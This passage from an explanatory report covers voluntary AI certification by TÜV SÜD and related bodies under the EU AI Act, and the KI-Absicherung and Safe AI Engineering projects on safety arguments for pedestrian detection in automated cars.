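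### When the law requires an outside inspector

The AI Act creates less compulsory business for inspectors than people often assume. Whether a high-risk system needs a notified body depends on what kind of system it is:

- If the AI is a safety part of a product that already needs outside inspection under EU law, as many medical devices do, the notified body for that product checks the AI requirements as well.
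- Providers of biometric systems, such as emotion recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards. Without such standards they need a notified body.
- For the other uses on the Act's list, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

TÜV SÜD writes in an undated announcement that a notified body must verify AI products "in higher risk classes". This is too broad, since many providers may verify such products themselves. In the same announcement, the company reports that the procedures for setting up and designating notified bodies for the Act are still under way, and it names no German body that has completed them.

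Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were late. Providers should check the current text of the law before planning around any of these dates.

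TÜV SÜD sells a voluntary conformity certificate to manufacturers who want an independent opinion before the compulsory procedure. It reviews the technical documentation and certifies that the product meets some or all of the Act's general technical requirements. The certificate does not entitle the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the product, and the manufacturer must still issue its own legal declaration of conformity.

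### TÜV SÜD's mark for low-risk AI

TÜV SÜD also issues its own test mark for systems that are not subject to the Act's strict requirements. The mark covers the same kind of system as MISSION KI's standard, even though the TÜV AI.Lab, which TÜV SÜD part-owns, helped to develop that standard.

According to TÜV SÜD, the first uses are software that controls automatic sliding doors to reduce a building's energy loss, and driverless vehicles that carry goods around factories and coordinate their routes. The company writes a separate test programme for each kind of application, covering factors such as energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety (whether the equipment stays safe when something goes wrong). TÜV SÜD's announcement does not include the programme for sliding doors, but a tester would probably measure how much heating energy the software saves and check that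 the door never closes on a slow walker.

The three offers differ mainly in who makes the judgement and what the customer receives.

| | MISSION KI standard | TÜV SÜD low-risk mark | TÜV SÜD conformity certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Systems below the high-risk threshold | Systems outside the Act's strict requirements | Makers preparing for the Act's conformity procedure |
| Who judges | The provider; outside validation is optional | TÜV SÜD | TÜV SÜD |
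| Judged against | One set of criteria for all uses | A test programme for each application | Some or all general technical requirements of the Act |
| Result | A report | A mark customers can see | A certificate, without the right to the CE mark |

Unlike MISSION KI's self-assessment, the mark involves an independent assessor, but buyers learn less about the criteria. Anyone can look up MISSION KI's criteria, disagree with them and check whether the provider applied them sensibly. With the mark, buyers have to trust that TÜV SÜD chose demanding tests. The mark also covers energy efficiency, which is not one of MISSION KI's dimensions. TÜV SÜD's announcement does not mention non-discrimination, which MISSION KI does cover, but this would hardly matter for a factory vehicle.

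### Competing marks

In late 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced that the TÜV organisations had finished the pilot phase of their first joint AI certification programme and put it into regular operation. Its certificate is probably the one that Tageblatt reported as a plan in September, presenting it as help for people who wonder whether an AI system's answers are correct or whether they can safely give it sensitive data. That same month, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertised an independent certification called TRUSTIFAI, a name the research centre DFKI also uses for its own work on AI testing.

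There is a reasonable case for letting these marks compete. Nobody knows yet which tests predict whether an AI system will work well in use, and several organisations trying different tests may find out sooner than one committee would. A programme written for sliding doors can be far more specific than a general standard. Companies can also get a mark now, without waiting for the European standards, and competition should keep the price down.

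One argument against testing as a service is that customers who see a badge on a product cannot tell what it certifies. Providers pay for their own tests and can choose the organisation most likely to pass them. If buyers cannot tell a strict mark from a lenient one, providers benefit from choosing the lenient one, and strict testers lose business. TÜV SÜD's mark, its conformity certificate and the joint TÜV programme add to the confusion because they all use the name TÜV.

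Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist* (2026) asked whether systems like ChatGPT would ever get a TÜV sticker like the one on German number plates. Car inspectors compete on price and convenience. Drivers can go to TÜV, its rival DEKRA or others, but every inspector works through the same legal checklist, so the sticker means the same thing wherever they got it. Testers of low-risk AI currently compete on the content of the test as well, which seems harder to justify once a public standard exists. They could check a product against MISSION KI's criteria and add tests for the particular use.

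### Advising and testing under one roof

VDE owns half of the hub and sells similar help itself, such as consulting on MISSION KI's standard. It has not said which customers should go to the hub and which to VDE. VDE also tests and certifies products, so a manufacturer could in principle take advice from the hub and later ask VDE for a certificate.

Suppose the hub advises a maker of hospital software that 500 test images are enough, and VDE later examines the product. If VDE's tester thinks the maker needed 5,000, failing the product would embarrass the hub, which VDE half owns, and annoy a customer who followed the hub's advice. This could influence the result even if everyone is honest, because the tester may look less hard at a decision that colleagues recommended.

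TÜV SÜD has a similar problem within one company, since it sells training and gap assessments alongside its conformity certificate. In a gap assessment, the assessor lists where a manufacturer's product falls short of the requirements. This is fairly harmless on its own, but it becomes a conflict of interest when the same people also suggest how to close the gaps and then judge the result.

The AI Act bars notified bodies from activities that could compromise their independence, particularly consultancy. This rule does not cover voluntary marks. The hub and the lab are separate companies, which puts some distance between those who develop or advise and those who inspect, but their owners still profit from both activities. A buyer who relies on a voluntary mark should ask whether the organisation that awarded it, or a sister company, also advised the manufacturer.

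### Links to Zertifizierte KI

The documented connection between these two companies and Zertifizierte KI is MISSION KI's consortium. VDE's *Focus on the quality of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists both companies as members alongside Fraunhofer IAIS. Hesse's and VDE's descriptions of the hub do not mention Zertifizierte KI, nor does EUSAiR's profile of the lab.

A closer link between the TÜV companies and the catalogue would have been natural, because the 2019 plan for the catalogue left assessment to technical inspection organisations, of which the TÜV companies are the best known in Germany. But when TÜV SÜD describes the low-risk mark, it refers to its own test programmes and does not mention the catalogue.

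## KI-Absicherung and the safety argument for pedestrian detection

From July 2019 to June 2022, the German research project KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance") studied how to show that AI in a self-driving car is safe enough to use. The TÜV AI.Lab and Hesse's hub deal with many kinds of product, but the partners in KI-Absicherung worked on a single function, using a neural network to find pedestrians in camera and laser-scanner data.

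### Partners and money

The car industry association VDA, a separate body from the electrical engineers' VDE, started KI-Absicherung. The project's budget was €41 million, of which the federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, Volkswagen led the consortium, and the institute was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. A later Fraunhofer IAIS press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), describes the project as led by the institute. The earlier account is more likely to be right, because *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a talk from Volkswagen's side, gives the same division of roles.

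Sources also differ on the number of partners, but only because they count differently. *AI assurance*, by Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute in Munich that took part, gives 28. Fraunhofer IAIS lists 24 partners, three external technology companies and a firm that managed the project, which also makes 28. Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's account, adds that there were subcontractors. This may be why the research institute fortiss describes its contributions in its own *KI Absicherung* although it is not on the partner list.

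KI-Absicherung was the first of four projects in the VDA's "KI Familie". *When AI takes the wheel* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), names the other three as KI Delta Learning, KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen. According to fortiss' *Project closure*, KI Wissen had 15 partners, worked on hybrid AI methods and presented its final results in March 2024.

### From a street scene to a safety argument

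To argue that software is safe, car makers usually specify what it must do and then check that it does it. But nobody can specify in this way which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. Test drives are not enough either. Hüger pointed out that streets are full of unforeseen situations and that every software update changes the tested system.

The partners therefore set out to build a safety argument. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) presents the overall method, in which they start from the risks and collect evidence that the developers have dealt with them.

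The first step is to define where pedestrian detection must work. *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report by the car parts supplier Valeo, includes a digital street map and a formal vocabulary for describing pedestrians at junctions. Other partners generated artificial street scenes for training and testing, including rare cases that would be hard or dangerous to stage.

The second step is to name the ways in which the network can fail. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, sorts most of them into three groups:

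- Weaknesses in the data include wrong labels, training images that do not represent real streets, and rare dangerous situations that the training images leave out.
- Weaknesses of the network itself include unreliable confidence scores, behaviour that people cannot understand, and brittleness, where a small disturbance in the image changes the result.
- Weaknesses in the metrics arise when a test score does not reflect danger.

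The developers then choose how to measure each weakness and try to reduce it. Hüger's example is brittleness. The network must still perform well under disturbances it could reasonably meet, such as rain or sensor noise, so the developers measure its performance on disturbed images. One remedy, AugMix, trains the network on mixtures of altered images. The developers then test it on 14 kinds of disturbance that were not in the training data. If the score improves enough, they can use the test result as evidence in the safety argument.

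By late 2021 the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 such methods. Many of them appear in a survey by project members, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021).

In the last step, the partners combined the evidence into one argument, drawn as a tree with the main safety claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. An AI developer worked on each piece with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy", because AI developers rarely know what a safety engineer will accept as proof and few safety engineers know how a network fails. Schwalbe adds that test results count as evidence only if the test measures the right thing, the developers apply it correctly and the test data represent real use.

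### Hidden pedestrians, step by step

Parked cars and other people often hide part of a pedestrian. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), Feifel, Franke and colleagues collected the results of ten detectors by other teams on CityPersons, a set of street images. Where results were available, average miss rates ranged from 5.8% to 7.3% for people who were at least 90% visible, and from 32.6% to 53.3% for people who were more than 35% hidden. In a test in *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector still missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians, compared with 3% of visible ones.

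Applied to this weakness, the method could run as follows.

1. The developers set limits. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, which is not a result of the project, suggests pedestrians between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden.
2. They name the weakness: the network misses people who are partly hidden but within those limits. One likely cause is that the training images contain too few of them.
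3. They measure the miss rate separately for people behind objects, people behind other people, and people behind both.
4. They add artificial scenes with partly hidden pedestrians to the training data. They also add a check that compares successive images, since someone hidden in one image may be visible in the next.
5. They claim that the detector finds partly hidden pedestrians early enough for the car to brake. The evidence is the miss rate before and after the changes, and an analysis showing that the test images cover all three kinds of hiding.

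The limits in the first step make the claim provable, but they leave out some of the most dangerous cases. A child who is 80% hidden behind a van is outside the limits but may still run into the road. The argument therefore has to include an assumption about the rest of the car, for example that it slows down beside parked vehicles. Nagel explains that KI-Absicherung dealt only with single AI functions, while a sister project, VVM, dealt with the full chain from sensors to driving.

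*Occlusion for Free* presents a monitor that runs while the car is driving. It estimates a pedestrian's distance in two ways from a single camera and treats disagreement between the estimates as a sign that something is hiding part of the body. Given one largely hidden pedestrian and one fully visible one, both already found by the detector, it gives the hidden one the higher score about 91% of the time. The car could then treat the estimated distance with caution. The monitor works only on pedestrians the detector has found, so it can't help with the 27% that the detector missed.

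### An experiment with 44 detectors

Feifel and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2022 with money from KI-Absicherung, but posted it only in 2025. It deals with the third group of weaknesses, test scores that do not reflect danger. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), one of the papers behind the project's list of weaknesses, gives the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect someone 500 metres away. This hardly matters, yet common scores count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

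Feifel and colleagues trained four network designs 11 times each and tested the resulting 44 detectors on CityPersons. The standard score leaves out people who are more than 35% hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. It averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image.

To make the score better reflect the danger, they first worked out which pedestrians a car at 30 km/h could hit even if it braked at once. They added up 12 metres of braking on a slippery road, 4 metres travelled while the computer processes the image, 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front, and a margin of 2 metres. At the resulting distance of 22 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in the image. They classed the 348 clearly visible people who were at least that many pixels high as safety-critical. They counted a detection as a false alarm only if it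 was a "ghost", with no real pedestrian nearby.

| Network design | Average miss rate, standard score | Average miss rate, nearby visible pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The same design ranks first on both the standard score and the new one, but MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last on the new score, and FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second. With only 11 training runs per design, the difference between the top two on the new score could be chance. A developer who used the standard score to choose among the other three designs would pick MDLA-UP-34, which misses the most people close to the car.

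Averages still don't show how a detector performs at the setting a car would use. Feifel and colleagues therefore looked for the strictest confidence threshold at which each detector missed as few nearby people as possible. Of the 44 detectors, 37 found all 348 people, and the other seven missed one each. At these thresholds, the lowest rate for any detector was 0.48 false alarms per image. Hüger says such a system has to process about 20 images per second, so even that detector would give the car nearly ten false alarms a second unless later software filtered them out.

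The experiment shows that the choice of score matters, but it is much weaker evidence that any of these detectors is safe. By the same calculation as for the mushroom app, even a detector that missed none of 348 people could still have a true miss rate of about 0.9%. Feifel and colleagues also used the same images to choose the best version of each detector, set its threshold and report the result, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images.

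They also excluded largely hidden people from the safety-critical group, however close to the car, so the new score does not cover the child behind the van either. They sorted hidden pedestrians into the three kinds used in the example above, but did not publish miss rates for them and left detectors designed for this problem to future work.

### Joining the evidence

A safety argument needs more than good test results, because someone has to decide how much confidence the results justify together. For example, one test may support the claim that a detector copes with rain, while another supports the claim that the test images are representative. The partners tried Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining degrees of belief, on a simplified argument about robustness.

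At Fraunhofer IKS, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) examined this approach more closely in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. They addressed a different weakness, detectors that draw the box around a pedestrian in slightly the wrong place, by adding a cautious correction step after the network. They then wrote an argument that the correction works and translated the argument into formal logic. Theorem-proving software showed that it lacked some necessary claims, so an argument can look complete to experts and still have gaps. The exercise also exposed limits in the Dempster-Shafer rules.

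The metrics fortiss worked on measure how completely a set of test images covers the possible inputs. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) argues that such coverage measures have no direct connection to safety, because what counts as dangerous depends on the task. Adding thousands of varied images of empty pavements, for example, could raise a coverage score without testing whether the car will stop for a child.

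### One function or many applications

An assessor using the Fraunhofer catalogue could examine the same detector and would also ask about matters that KI-Absicherung largely left aside, such as data protection. But the catalogue does not set thresholds, so its users would have to work out the 22 metres themselves.

Such details do not transfer easily. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives about 45 metres, and a pedestrian at that distance appears only about half as tall in the image. The developers would need a new threshold and new tests, even with the same function and camera. The catalogue's questions would still apply to a program that sorts job applications, but the calculation would be useless there.

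In-depth work is also expensive, though it is easier to justify for a function whose failure can kill someone than for an art installation. Nagel counts 147 planned results, including 81 documents, 31 pieces of software and 11 neural networks. Most of the money went into developing the method, so a company that reuses it should pay far less. Fraunhofer IAIS describes the main outcome as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument, which falls short of an approved detector.

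### Why the AI Act treats cars differently

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides EU product laws into two lists. Providers of high-risk AI in products covered by the first list, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. The second list contains laws with their own official approval systems for cars, aircraft, trains and ships. It includes Regulation 2018/858 on the type approval of motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their safety. Under type approval, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it.

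A pedestrian detector in such a car can still count as high-risk AI. But under Article 2(2), almost all of the Act's duties, including the conformity assessment, do not apply to it directly. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes further rules under the two vehicle regulations. According to the preamble, lawmakers did not want to interfere with existing approval and enforcement systems.

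A car maker therefore has to convince a vehicle approval authority rather than a notified body under the AI Act. Hüger presented the safety argument as necessary for getting permission to put such cars on the road. The arrangement avoids two approvals for one car, but the Act's requirements apply to cars only when the Commission writes them into vehicle law.

### People shared with Zertifizierte KI

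The clearest link between KI-Absicherung and Zertifizierte KI is their shared staff. The English edition of the Fraunhofer catalogue names 14 authors, and seven of them, including Maximilian Poretschkin and Michael Mock, are also on Bär's author list for KI-Absicherung's survey of methods. The survey came out in April 2021 and the catalogue three months later, so the seven were probably working on both at once.

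Mock's involvement in both lines of work goes back further. He was first author of the paper on KI-Absicherung's overall method and co-wrote the 2019 white paper that laid the groundwork for the catalogue, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Cremers, Englander and colleagues). KI-Absicherung began only two months after the catalogue was announced, and none of the institutions involved says that one line of work grew out of the other.

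By 2024, Poretschkin was leading a team at Fraunhofer IAIS called "KI-Absicherung und Zertifizierung" (AI assurance and certification). In February 2025 the institute announced a new department under him, AI Assurance and Assessments, and named both projects as sources of its expertise. The department helps companies comply with the AI Act, tests AI systems and sells software that automates tests. Poretschkin said the institute had already examined many companies' AI applications against its criteria, but the institute named none of the companies in the announcement.

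### Safe AI Engineering

The VDA's next project on the subject, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project builds on the results of KI-Absicherung. The software company DXC Luxoft and DLR lead the project, which has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, of which the federal economics ministry pays €17.2 million.

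Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the science in the first project, does not appear to take part in its successor. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* names only two Fraunhofer institutes, IKS and IESE, and neither DLR nor Fraunhofer IKS explains why IAIS is absent. Ten of the original 24 partners are back, including Bosch, Opel and Valeo.

The TÜV AI.Lab and the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute are new participants. Their presence could be useful because KI-Absicherung's consensus was mainly among manufacturers, suppliers and researchers, and an inspector may not accept an argument that convinces the people who built a detector.

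The partners are again working on pedestrian detection, but they now want to cover the function's whole life, including monitoring and improvement after launch. According to DLR's *Safe AI Engineering*, they will test their methods in three use cases of increasing difficulty, from static scenes to complex moving traffic. DLR does not describe the individual scenes, but the moving ones could address one limit of the 2022 experiment, which evaluated each image separately. In moving traffic, a system can miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in the next, early enough to brake.

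The project uses three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot see well enough in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and KI-Absicherung's partners planned to feed their results into it. Its influence may reach beyond cars, as Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues point to its detailed safety process for machine learning in their work on protecting workers around autonomous machines in factories. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, work on an international report about applying the standard began in June 2026.

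One early publication from the project, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), returns to the problem of quantifying the confidence that a safety argument deserves. The partners held a midterm event in Hanover on 16 September 2026. IAA Transportation's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* advertised talks, an exhibition and demonstrations of how to build AI into automated driving systems, but gave no test results. The project pages of DLR and Fraunhofer IKS do not report any either.
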